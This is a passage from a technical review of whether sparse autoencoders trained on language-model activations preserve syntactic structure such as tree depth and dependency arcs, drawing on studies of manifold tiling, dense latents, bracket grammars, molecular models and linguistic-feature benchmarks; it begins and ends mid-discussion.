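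A TopK SAE has no such threshold, but it keeps only *k* latents active on each token. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the least useful active latent on a typical word explains 0.1% of the variance. A latent for a single depth direction that explains 2% would easily be worth including. If the 2% were spread evenly over 50 directions, each would explain only 0.04%, and a more useful latent would be active instead. The variance explained per active latent therefore matters more than the total. This is one reason to expect an SAE to preserve depth better than tree distance. Limisiewicz and Mareček found that a single dimension held most of the readable depth, while distance needed many more.

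### Depth on a curve

A model could also use a curve, which falls between the extremes of a straight line and nine separate directions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found one for a different kind of count in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters on low-dimensional curved manifolds, and families of sparse features divide these curves into pieces. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular area.

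An example shows why sparsity favours such pieces. If the nine depths are equally spaced along a half circle of radius 1, with the decoder's constant at its centre, three latents pointing left, right and up can reproduce all nine points. On average, 1.67 of them are active, with a total activation of 1.23. With nine latents, one pointing at each depth, only one is active at a time, with an activation of 1. This local code is better on both measures, although it uses three times as many dictionary entries.

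The encoder can also produce these local detectors. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, which can separate any single point on the half circle from the rest but can't separate depth 4 from both depth 3 and depth 5 on a straight line. A slight bend in the model's representation could therefore turn one dense depth latent into a set of local detectors.

In open-weight models, T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports SAE features whose activation rises and then falls as the position in a line increases. Automatically generated labels often missed these features' role in counting. Labels could easily miss depth in the same way, because a latent that peaks at depth 4 will be active on words with little else in common. Neither study tested syntax, but character counting shows that a real model can store a graded count on a curve.

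### When a group of latents captures a curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* generalises the sum of features in the linear representation hypothesis by letting each active feature contribute a point on a manifold, which may be a line, a circle or a more complicated shape. The paper distinguishes a manifold's intrinsic dimension from the dimension of the flat space it occupies. A circle, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle gives the position on it, but it occupies a two-dimensional plane.

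Capture requires one fixed group of latents, no larger than this second dimension (that of the flat space), to reproduce every point on the shape to within a small error. Both forms of tiling, shattering and dilution, use more latents than that. The groups active in different regions of the shape hardly overlap in shattering but overlap a great deal in dilution.

For depth, the dense latent on the straight line is a clear case of capture. The nine detectors on the half circle are a case of shattering, because nine latents share a shape that occupies only two dimensions. Nine detectors for nine perpendicular directions would also activate one at a time, but that representation needs nine dimensions. We therefore can't tell whether the SAE has broken up a compact representation just from finding latents that each respond to one depth.

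The study proves that capture must occur under certain conditions:

- The shape lies in a flat space of *k* dimensions.
- Exactly *k* of the dictionary's directions span that space.
- No two directions in the dictionary have a cosine larger in size than μ, and μ < 1/(2*k* − 1).
- The reconstruction error on the shape is small.

The *k* latents then reproduce the shape with an error of the same order as the reconstruction error. The theorem applies to an idealised encoder that picks directions one at a time to fit the activation. A trained SAE encodes in a single step and may pick different ones. The idealised encoder can also use negative weights, which an SAE cannot.

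The condition on μ is mild for a depth line, where *k* = 1 and μ only has to be below 1, but severe for a larger subspace. At *k* = 64, the lower end of the range where Hewitt and Manning's distance probes stopped improving, μ would have to be below 0.008. The smaller SAEs in the study have 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions. The Welch bound, a standard result on packing directions, implies that some pair of these directions has a cosine of at least 0.0146 in absolute value, so the theorem cannot apply to these dictionaries for *k* above 34. A single pair of nearly opposite latents in the dictionary also violates the condition for every *k* above 1. Capture could still occur in such cases, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

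### Capture in synthetic data and in Llama

The study tested the theory on constructed data, where the right answer is known. It built 48 shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each data point was a sum of points from four randomly chosen shapes, embedded in 128 dimensions. The study trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such sums, with *k* from 3 to 25. For each shape, it selected the few latents whose decoder directions fitted the shape best and measured how well those latents alone reconstructed the shape's contribution.

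Compact capture worked only in a narrow range of *k*, the number of active latents. When *k* was too low, unrelated shapes shared latents, and when it was too high, several redundant latents were active at each point. The best value also depended on the measure. The reconstruction test peaked near *k* = 4, while groups of related latents stood out most clearly at 8 to 16. The higher range is closer to what one would expect, because compactly covering four shapes of two or three dimensions takes about ten latents in total. We can't calculate *k* this way for real activations, because nobody knows how many dimensions are in use on a given token.

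The study then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B:

- the standard type with an L1 penalty
- JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold
- TopK
- BatchTopK
- Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

The test texts varied one property at a time, such as temperature, age, the day of the week or the year. These properties formed lines and curves in the original activations. When the experimenters moved an activation gradually from one value towards the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the model appears to use these shapes.

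The SAEs did not capture the shapes compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as the test allowed more latents, and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above each shape's dimension. The study calls this dilution. In most SAEs, some of the latents for years responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, and others carried information about the decade. A depth scale could be split up in a similarly unexpected way, so a search limited to latents whose activation rises steadily with depth might miss most of it.

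None of the nine test sets involves a parse tree, although the introduction cites the polar probe as an example of geometric structure. The closest test set is sentence length, so applying the finding to parse trees is an inference. It seems reasonable for depth, which is a graded quantity like age or temperature. It is weaker for arcs, because the arrangement of the words changes with every sentence, unlike the fixed circle of the days of the week.

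### Finding the latents that belong together

If depth is diluted, researchers have to find the whole group of latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* looks at which latents are active together, because a search for similar decoder directions can miss members of the group. In a captured shape, these directions may be at right angles, and in a tiled shape, the latents for distant pieces may point in different directions.

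It records only whether each latent is on or off and fits an Ising model, a statistical model from physics. Each latent gets a term for how often it is active, and each pair gets a coupling that measures their direct association after accounting for all the other latents. Within a group, the couplings are positive in capture, because the latents are active together, and negative in shattering, because one latent's activity rules out the others. Dilution gives a mixture.

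These couplings correctly grouped the top three latents for each of colours, days and temperature, but similarity between decoder directions did not. Without labels, the method recovered temperature, colours and political bias from a BatchTopK SAE. It also found a group of latents for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. However, such recovery is unreliable, according to the study, because latents that respond to several properties obscure the pattern.

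The method has a further problem with syntax because it deliberately discounts latents that are active almost everywhere, which co-occur with everything. A dense latent that encodes depth would get a large frequency term and weak couplings, so it would probably not appear in any group. The method also records only whether a latent is on or off, which discards the value that encodes depth.

The groups were more consistent across SAEs than single latents were. Different SAEs trained on the same activations had poorly matching dictionaries, but their codes for a given shape had much the same geometry. Two SAEs with different latents for depth could therefore still arrange the depth values in much the same way.

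### Graded properties compete with rare ones

Tiling uses up latents that the SAE could spend on something else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as the problem of dividing *N* latents among features. If feature *i* occurs with frequency *p*ᵢ and has loss *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ) when it gets *n*ᵢ latents, the best division minimises

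$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

An SAE needs only one latent to represent an on/off feature, and a second brings no benefit. If all features are on/off, an SAE with *N* latents learns the *N* most frequent ones.

An SAE can keep using more latents to represent a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle and found that the loss decreased slightly as more latents tiled it. The loss falls because finer tiling reduces the L1 penalty. For points at radius 1, four latents along the axes need an average total activation of 4/π, or about 1.27. Very fine tiling needs a total of about 1, which reduces the penalty by about a fifth.

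The consequences for rare features depend on two rates. Let the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature fall as *i*<sup>−(1+α)</sup>, and let the loss on a feature with *n* latents fall as *n*<sup>−β</sup>. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that get any latents grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents cover only about five times as many features. In a simulation where the most frequent feature was the only manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features.

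This may not happen in practice, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. When they let the points vary in distance from the origin as well as in direction, adding latents stopped helping the SAEs at about two per dimension, one for each sign. This is probably because a flat boundary that cuts off a small arc at radius 1 cuts off a much wider one at radius 2, so the latent no longer covers only a narrow range of directions. In the dictionaries they examined for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, very few latents had a near-duplicate. In the dictionary they checked more closely, the duplicates were never active.

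Every word has a depth, so depth is about as frequent as a feature can be and would have priority in this competition. But it has few values. Nine detectors are enough for nine depths, so depth alone could not take up thousands of latents. Combinations of depth with relation types or particular words could take up many more.

### Each encoder favours certain shapes

The type of SAE also affects which latents are possible. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, analyse the region of activation space in which a latent can be active:

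| Encoder | Region where a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | one side of a flat boundary | those that a flat boundary separates from all others |
| TopK | a set of cones | those that differ in angle and all have the same dimension |
| SpaDE | an area around a learned point | those that differ in distance |

Hindupur and colleagues propose an alternative called SpaDE. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and is active when the activation is close to that point. The latent values always add up to 1, but the number of active latents can vary.

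If depth is encoded along a straight line, a ReLU latent can detect "depth 3 or more" but not "exactly depth 3". TopK latents without individual biases cannot separate depths on the same side of the constant term, because those depths all lie at the same angle. SpaDE could put one prototype at each depth. In a two-dimensional test with clusters of points, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified a linearly separable cluster perfectly, but their F1 score was at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. SpaDE scored 1.0 on both.

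A TopK SAE has a different problem because it activates the same number of latents, *k*, for every input. Hindupur and colleagues created five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, and a TopK SAE reconstructed each cluster well only when *k* was larger than that cluster's dimension. In the arc code, a word at depth 8 needs eight latents for its position in the tree and a word at depth 1 needs one, so a fixed *k* would leave deep words with fewer latents for everything else.

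SpaDE also performed best on a small transformer trained on an artificial English grammar, but the concepts there were parts of speech, not depths or arcs. SpaDE has a serious weakness on ordinary language models, where an activation combines many properties. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* proves that prototypes covering such sums cannot in general lie close to the shape of any one property. A prototype would stand for something like "*car*, at depth 1, in a news text" instead of depth 1 alone. SpaDE also explained only about 62% of the variance on Llama-3.1-8B. Directions that are added together are better suited to separating depth from a word's other properties, though they are worse at isolating a single depth on a line.

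### Properties that are always present

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that a sparse code does not have to lose a property just because it is present on every token. The paper studies dense latents, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. Such latents are common in trained SAEs, and some researchers have tried to remove them with an extra penalty.

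To test whether SAE training itself creates dense latents, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of the dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The density therefore seems to come from the model's activations.

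Sun and colleagues found that many dense latents form nearly opposite pairs, so that two latents cover one line. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens had such a partner. An L1 penalty favours the same arrangement for the depth line, but they found it in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. The geometry alone could explain the pairs, because a line that extends both ways from the constant term needs two latents if latent values can't be negative.

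Several kinds of dense latent carry information related to syntax. Some, found mostly before layer 10, track how far a token is from the start of the sentence. Others distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words, with an AUC of about 0.8. So an SAE can preserve graded and widespread properties, and an extra penalty on density could remove a latent that tracks tree depth.

Sun and colleagues report no dense latents for tree depth, but they did not test for it, and they explained less than half of the dense latents. Some of the unexplained latents could represent depth, or depth could be mixed into the latents for sentence position. Dense latents are active together so often that the sparsity objective does little to keep two such properties on separate axes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their latents may span the right subspace without aligning with the model's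 own features, which is the same rotation problem that the structural probe has. Sentence position is also a likely confound, since a word inside a late subordinate clause is both far from the start and deep in the tree. A convincing depth latent would have to distinguish words at the same position but at different depths.

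## Sparse dictionaries trained on artificial grammars

In natural text, a failed search for a depth latent is hard to interpret. The dictionary may lack such a latent, the parser may have labelled the test sentences wrongly, or the model may follow a different annotation scheme. Artificial grammars rule out labelling errors because a short program can compute the structure of every string exactly.

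The simplest examples are Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) defines the depth at a position as the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Some researchers count only the brackets before the token, which shifts each value by one:

| Token | ( | [ | ] | ( | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
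| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Open brackets before it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Open brackets after it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Position of its partner | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Bracket depth resembles constituency depth, which also counts the brackets open around a word. The link between an opening bracket and the bracket that closes it is the closest thing to a dependency arc.

Exact labels describe the string, but they don't show how the model stores it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) write that a search for a grammatical feature can fail because of the chosen representation, the dictionary's constraints, the training data or the encoder. All four still apply to a bracket language.

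### Three grammars and many dictionaries

Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, a study first released as a preprint in 2024, trained SAEs on models of three artificial languages:

- Dyck-2 has two types of bracket, so its vocabulary is four symbols.
- Expr consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator first. It has ten digits and nine operators, which take one, two or three arguments.
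- English is a fragment with six parts of speech and ten words for each. It has subjects, verbs and objects but no relative clauses or agreement.

A counter is enough to parse Expr. It starts at 1, for the one expression the string must contain, and a token with *n* arguments adds *n* − 1. In the string *bin 3 un 7*, where *bin* takes two arguments and *un* takes one, the counter goes from 1 to 2, 1, 1 and 0. Dyck-2 needs a stack, because a closing bracket must match the type of the last bracket still open.

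For each language, Menon and colleagues trained a transformer with two blocks and 128-dimensional activations. More than 99% of the strings these models generated were valid. The SAEs reconstructed the first block's output and had 128 to 1,024 latents. Some used an L1 penalty and others used the TopK rule, with four ways of normalising the vectors.

To find interpretable latents, Menon and colleagues inspected them by hand, guessed an explanation for each and computed the correlation between the latent's activation and the explanation. They limited the search to SAEs with good reconstructions. They list these latents:

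| Language | Latent is active on | Correlation | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | depth 11 or more | 0.924 | 1,024 latents, *k* = 128 |
| Dyck-2 | positions with no open bracket of one type | 0.925 | same |
| Dyck-2 | positions with no open bracket of the other type | 0.814 | same |
| Dyck-2 | everything at depth 0, and some brackets at depth 1 | 0.912 | same |
| Expr | positions where exactly one expression is missing | 0.972 | 256 latents, *k* = 16 |
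| Expr | the last token | 0.984 | 1,024 latents, L1 |
| English | adverbs | 0.999 | 1,024 latents, *k* = 128 |
| English | adjectives | 0.985 | same |
| English | verbs | 0.964 | same |
| English | conjunctions | 0.932 | same |

Menon and colleagues consider the latent for one missing expression strong evidence that the model keeps a counter, since finding these positions without a counter would take a much more complicated algorithm. The latent is weaker evidence about the dictionary, because it distinguishes a count of 1 from all other counts but not a count of 2 from one of 5.

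Other Dyck-2 latents match brackets to their partners, mostly at low depths. Their activations fall into a few narrow ranges, and the value at an opening bracket, together with the depth, determines the value at its partner. These latents come closer to representing a link between two tokens than any others in the study. But because there are only a few ranges, many pairs must share a value, so the value alone cannot identify the partner.

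### One threshold and the whole depth scale

The latent that activates at depth 11 or more comes from a model whose strings had a mean depth of 8.3. Menon and colleagues found that such thresholds usually lie above the mean. This latent captures only one step of a graded variable. It separates depth 10 from depth 11 but doesn't distinguish depth 3 from depth 9, because it is inactive at both.

If every latent is simply on or off, recovering depth takes one latent for each step, because depth is the number of thresholds a token has reached:

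$$\text{depth} = \sum_{D=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\text{depth} \ge D],$$

where *M* is the greatest depth. For depths up to 16, that means 16 latents, a case of tiling if the model stores depth along a single line. The Dyck-2 latents in the table cover the two ends of the scale. They don't separate the depths from 2 to 10 when brackets of both types are open.

A graded latent would need much less help. Suppose that the latent's value rises with depth above the threshold, so that *z*₁ = ReLU(depth − 10). One further latent with *z*₂ = ReLU(10 − depth) would then be enough, since

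$$\text{depth} = 10 + z_1 - z_2.$$

This is the opposed pair from the previous section, with the constant at depth 10. Hindupur and colleagues' analysis also predicts a threshold for a ReLU latent if the model stores depth along a line.

We can't determine which kind of latent this is from the reported correlation of 0.924. If depths from 0 to 16 were equally common, a pure on/off latent would correlate perfectly with the explanation "depth 11 or more", and the graded latent *z*₁ would correlate at 0.85. The real depths have a different distribution, so one would have to plot the latent's mean activation at each depth to distinguish the two.

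Under the same assumption, the pure on/off latent would have a correlation of 0.83 with depth itself. A latent that only sorts tokens into two groups can therefore look like a good depth latent. Position could also contribute to the score. No token can reach depth 11 near the beginning of a string, and every bracket must be closed by the end, so a latent that activates in the middle of the string would also correlate with depth. Comparing tokens at the same position but different depths would separate the two explanations.

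### L1 and TopK

Menon and colleagues measured reconstruction by letting the model generate strings with every first-block activation replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. The table shows the percentage of valid strings, averaged over dictionary sizes and sparsity settings:

| Normalised vectors | Dyck-2, L1 | Dyck-2, TopK | Expr, L1 | Expr, TopK | English, L1 | English, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
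| none | 0.01 | 49.27 | 33.31 | 99.88 | 0.29 | 92.46 |
| inputs and decoder directions | 0.00 | 3.48 | 6.50 | 69.14 | 1.13 | 50.12 |
| inputs | 0.01 | 50.02 | 0.06 | 99.76 | 0.01 | 80.79 |
| inputs and reconstructions | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

The SAEs that normalise decoder directions also have a learned constant term, which the others lack.

TopK does far better in most rows. Menon and colleagues also report that SAEs with an L1 penalty consistently failed to find interpretable features, although they list one exception, the latent for the last token of an Expr string. They searched only SAEs with good reconstructions, and few L1 SAEs can have qualified. Their finding is therefore little evidence of whether an L1 SAE that did reconstruct the activations well would contain a depth latent.

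The two methods also differ in how sparse their codes are. All the Dyck-2 latents in the list come from an SAE with *k* = 128 active latents, equal to the number of dimensions in the activation. Such an SAE could reconstruct every activation exactly with 128 perpendicular directions and their opposites, without finding any sparse structure. Sparsity may therefore have contributed little to the depth latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing methods at the same average sparsity. They also cite a synthetic experiment with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them at *k* = 20 but only 23.4% at *k* = 50.

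Normalisation matters especially for the L1 penalty. Without it, an SAE can lower the penalty by halving all its latent values and doubling the length of its decoder directions, which changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents.

The poor TopK results on Dyck-2 are unexpected for a language with four symbols. One likely reason is that Expr only requires a count, whereas Dyck-2 requires the order of the open brackets, and ten brackets of two types can occur in 1,024 orders. A small error in the activation could then produce a closing bracket of the wrong type.

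### Clamping a latent changed nothing

Menon and colleagues then tested whether the models use these latents. They set one latent to a fixed value on every token, decoded the altered code and ran the second block on the result. The values ranged from −*v* to *v*, where *v* is the largest value the latent reached in 1,280 strings.

For Expr, they gave the model unfinished strings and clamped the latent that is active when one expression is missing. If the model relied on this latent, a high value should make it stop after one more expression, and a low value should make it write too many or stop early. In the four examples they show, the strings needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model produced exactly that many whether the latent was clamped to −*v*, 0 or *v*.

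For English, they clamped the adjective latent at eleven values. Only nouns can follow an adjective in this grammar, so a high value should have produced more nouns. Neither the mix of parts of speech nor the share of grammatical sentences changed visibly, and latents for other parts of speech gave similar results.

Menon and colleagues conclude that the latents are only correlated with these properties. This seems right for the individual latents, but the experiment doesn't show that the model doesn't use the counter. Other latents may encode the same count, and the second block can still attend to earlier tokens and count again. Lamsiyah and colleagues note more generally that redundant pathways can make a feature dispensable even if the model normally uses it. Clamping a group of latents would be a stronger test.

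They report no clamping test for the Dyck-2 depth latent, so it is unknown whether the model uses that latent. One could also remove a depth direction found by a probe, as Singh (2026) does in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*.

### Training for causal effects

Menon and colleagues next added a term to the SAE's training loss that rewards latents with predictable effects. If *g*(*z*) is the model's output when it continues from the code *z*, the new term pushes the SAE towards

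$$g(\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda) z_2) \approx \lambda\, g(z_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(z_2),$$

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the codes of two tokens from the same string and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Mixing two codes should then mix the outputs in the same proportion.

This produced latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that had the expected effects. For example, raising the adjective latents led to more nouns. But the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply as soon as the mix of words changed noticeably. For Dyck-2 and Expr, the new SAEs had no interpretable latents.

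Menon and colleagues explain this by noting that the new term favors latents with roughly linear effects on the output. What can follow an adjective, a verb or an adverb is the same everywhere in a sentence, so the model can predict it without attention. What can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object, so predicting it requires information from earlier tokens, as it does for brackets and counters. That information reaches the current token through attention, which is highly non-linear. The training therefore worked for word classes but failed where the next token depends on the structure of the string, as it does in the case relevant to trees.

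### Bracket depth in molecular models

Menon and colleagues looked for depth latents without first training a probe to check how well the activations encode depth. Jindal and Ju (2026), in *SMolLM*, did both on the same models, small transformers trained on SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text. Parentheses enclose side branches, as in *CC(=O)O* for acetic acid, and matching digits mark where a ring closes. The models apply one block eight times instead of stacking different blocks. The two main versions have 53,000 and 206,000 parameters.

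After each pass through the block, Jindal and Ju trained linear probes and an SAE with 512 latents and a sparsity penalty. The SAE's training data came from 20,000 molecules, about 770,000 tokens. For each property, they looked for the latent with the highest correlation:

| Property | Measure | 53K model | 206K model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | probe accuracy | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Bracket depth | best latent's correlation | 0.64 | 0.55 |
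| Which rings are open | probe accuracy | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Which rings are open | best latent's correlation | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Token is a bracket | best latent's correlation | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Token is a ring digit | best latent's correlation | 0.99 | 0.93 |

These are the best values over the eight passes. In both models, the probe for depth was most accurate after pass 3. In the 53K model, the best latent's correlation had two nearly equal peaks, at passes 2 and 8, and fell to 0.49 in between. The SAE peaks come from a single training run, so these details may not be reliable. A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain the low correlations, since using ten times as many molecules either raised the 53K model's correlations or changed them by no more than 0.01.

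In both models, the best latent for "is a bracket" has a clearly higher correlation with its target than the best latent for depth, even though the probe predicts depth almost perfectly. An SAE can detect a bracket from the token itself, while depth depends on all the earlier brackets.

Jindal and Ju also switched off single attention heads. In the 206K model, removing one head on the first pass raised bracket errors by 23 percentage points without increasing ring or valence errors, but removing the whole first pass lowered validity by only 0.5 points. Jindal and Ju take this contrast as evidence that the effect is specific to one head. It also suggests that later passes can match brackets on their own if they start from undamaged activations. Neither result shows that the model uses the SAE's best depth latent.

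### A fair comparison of probe and latent

The difference between the probe's 98% accuracy and the latent's correlation of 0.64 does not show how much depth information the SAE lost. The probe uses the whole activation and learns from labelled examples, while the correlation is for a single latent that the SAE learned without labels. The scores also measure different things. Accuracy is the share of tokens whose depth is predicted correctly, and correlation is how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

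An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that 70% of tokens are at depth 0, 25% at depth 1 and 5% at depth 2. Some perfectly reliable on/off latents would then have these correlations with depth:

| Latent is active on | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|
| depth 1 or more | 0.93 |
| depth 1 only | 0.66 |
| depth 2 only | 0.66 |

Latents for "depth 1 only" and "depth 2 only" would together determine every token's depth, yet the better of the two would have a correlation of only 0.66 with depth. Correlations of 0.55 to 0.64 are therefore equally compatible with a dictionary that preserves depth completely but divides it among several latents and with one that has lost much of it. They are evidence against a single latent for depth, and probably also against one for "inside any bracket".

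In the example, always guessing depth 0 would be right 70% of the time, and Jindal and Ju report no such baseline. Their probe's accuracies are too high for guessing to explain, but the probe may outperform guessing by less than it appears to.

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing probes on SAE codes with probes on the original activations, given matched information. The counterpart of a single latent is a single probe direction, ⟨*p*, *x*⟩ + *c*, and both can be scored by correlation on new molecules. For a group, one could train the same depth classifier on the best latent, the best five and all 512, then compare each with a classifier on the full activation. Choosing the best latents also uses the labels, so it needs separate data.

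*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) makes a comparison closer to this one, but for chemical groups. It takes the best detector for each group in a 25-million-parameter SMILES model from the SAE, the raw activations, the principal components and randomly rotated axes. The SAE's detectors were more specific than those from the raw activations or principal components, which suggests that sparse training can provide better axes for some properties. But the result doesn't carry over directly to depth, which takes many values, because a chemical group is either present or absent.

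### From brackets to sentences

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports that a transformer trained on natural language also has a circuit that recognises nested brackets. If the model stores tree depth along a line, the argument about threshold latents should apply to it too, because the argument depends on the shape of the encoder and not on the language.

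Artificial grammars have far fewer symbols than ordinary text, which is a major difference. With four symbols, depth and bracket type probably account for much of the variation in the activations, so an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error considerably by representing them. In ordinary text, the activations also vary with word meaning and topic. Menon and colleagues expect the essence of their results to hold for natural data, but they acknowledge that varied text makes interpretable features harder to identify. A depth latent in a Dyck model is therefore weak evidence that a large model's dictionary will have one. The models are also tiny, and the largest dictionary in these two studies of nesting depth has only 1,024 latents.

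The depth of each token in a bracket string is also fixed as soon as the token appears, because each symbol changes the depth by exactly one and later symbols cannot alter earlier depths. In the English sentence *I prefer the morning flight*, by contrast, *morning* has a constituency depth of 5 under the analysis used earlier, but adding *through Denver* raises it to 6 because the longer phrase needs another layer. A left-to-right model has already computed the activation for *morning* by then. An SAE on such a model may lack an accurate depth latent because the activation never contained the final depth.

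English sentences can also be ambiguous, and so can some sentences in Menon and colleagues' artificial English, where three nouns joined by conjunctions can be grouped in two ways. In Dyck-2, each bracket has only one possible depth and partner, and the depths determine the partners. A closing bracket's partner is the nearest earlier opening bracket at the same depth, if depth is the number of brackets open just before an opening bracket or just after a closing one. Dependency depth doesn't determine heads, because a word at depth 2 between two words at depth 1 could depend on either. Even a complete set of depth latents would therefore not provide the arcs.

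## Sparse dictionaries trained on pretrained language models

In a bracket language, a short program can check every latent against the true depth. For a model trained on ordinary text, researchers need test sentences that isolate the property being studied, and their choice of sentences limits what they can find. The clearest syntactic results so far concern single latents for constructions such as the passive. There is less evidence on whole codes, and very little on groups of latents.

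### Single latents for constructions

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) searched the SAEs of all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B for latents matching 145 linguistic features, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. The features come from textbooks on morphology, syntax, semantics and pragmatics. For each feature, the dataset has 50 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair has the feature, and the other is a minimal edit that removes it while changing the meaning as little as possible. For the linking verb *be*, one pair is *My grandmother was a nurse* and *My grandmother worked as a nurse*.

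The selection has four steps:

1. Measure how much each latent's activation changes on average between the two versions, and keep the quarter of the latents with the largest changes.
2. Count a latent as "on" in a sentence if its activation reaches a threshold.
3. Compute two conditional probabilities over the pairs. Sufficiency is the probability that the latent is on in the original sentence, given that it is off in the edited one. Necessity is the probability that it is off in the edited sentence, given that it is on in the original.
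4. Rank the latents by the harmonic mean of the two probabilities, and let GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, judge from the activations of the top ten whether each one really encodes the feature.

Suppose a latent is on in both versions of 6 passive pairs, off in both versions of another 6, and on only in the passive version of the remaining 38. Sufficiency and necessity are then both 38/44, or 0.86. The harmonic mean is low if either probability is low, so a latent that is on in every sentence gets a low score.

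For syntactic features, the mean score of the selected latents was 0.82 in English and 0.86 in Chinese. The English scores for the other three areas were between 0.75 and 0.79. Jing and colleagues apparently chose and scored the latents on the same pairs, which inflates the scores somewhat. Each layer's SAE has more than 200,000 latents, so some will do well on 50 pairs by luck. GPT-4o's check probably removes many of these. Three linguists reviewed 290 candidates, and their judgments matched GPT-4o's on 279. Both rejected more than half of the sample, so a high score alone is not enough to identify a latent for a construction.

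In a further test, the latent for intransitive verbs was active in 74 of 80 sentences with such a verb and in none of the 320 control sentences, which used related constructions with transitive, ditransitive, linking or modal verbs.

### A construction is not a position in the tree

The result for intransitive verbs is nearly a result about arcs, since an intransitive verb has no object. But Llama processes text from left to right, so its activation for *sank* is the same in *The boat sank* and *The boat sank the raft*. A latent active on the verb can only reflect how that verb usually behaves or what came before it. A latent that depends on whether this sentence has an object would have to become active later, for instance on the full stop. The test counts sentences rather than tokens, so it doesn't distinguish these two kinds of latent.

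Most of the minimal edits leave a similar ambiguity. Changing *is eaten* to *eats* removes the passive, but it also removes an auxiliary and a participle. A latent for participles after a form of *be* would score as well as one that encodes that the subject undergoes the action. The sample answers in the instructions to GPT-4o include a latent for the passive described as "Detects passive participle forms". Such a latent is useful for finding passives, but it contains no information about which word is attached to which.

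The syntactic features in *LinguaLens* are word classes and constructions, such as linking verbs, direct objects, relative clauses and cleft sentences. A sentence either has a relative clause or doesn't, so an edit can remove it. No edit can remove depth, because every word has one. The method could still work for depth if the pairs changed the depth of some words and kept everything else about them constant:

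| Sentence | Depth of *the* | Depth of *pilot* | Depth of *left* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Last night the pilot left* | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *She thinks the pilot left* | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The last three words are the same and in the same positions in both sentences, but each is one level deeper in the second. A latent for "inside a complement clause" would also distinguish the two sentences, so the test would need a third sentence with one more level of embedding.

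Two other findings bear on whether single latents are the right unit for syntax. Jing and colleagues changed the values of latents for linking verbs in layer 18 and had GPT-4o judge whether the verbs became more or less prominent in the output. Raising the latents made the verbs more prominent in 52% of trials, compared with 24% for random latents. Setting the latents to zero made the verbs less prominent in 48%, compared with 40% for random latents. They suggest that other latents compensate for the missing one, which would mean that a group of latents represents the construction. But changing up to four latents for one feature together barely increased the effect, although they tried this only for similes and politeness.

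They also compared the latents for 24 features that exist in both languages. English and Chinese shared fewer latents for morphology and syntax than for semantics and pragmatics. In multilingual BERT, by contrast, Chi and colleagues found that one subspace grouped the same relation across languages. The models differ, but both results could hold even in a single model. Two latents with different directions can look alike in a probe's small subspace because the probe discards the part in which they differ.

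### Garden-path sentences and whole codes

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) tested whether the similarities between whole SAE codes follow the correct parse of garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong parse at first. In *The old man the boat*, most people read *the old man* as a phrase and get stuck at the second *the*. In the correct parse, *the old* is the subject and *man* is a verb meaning "to crew".

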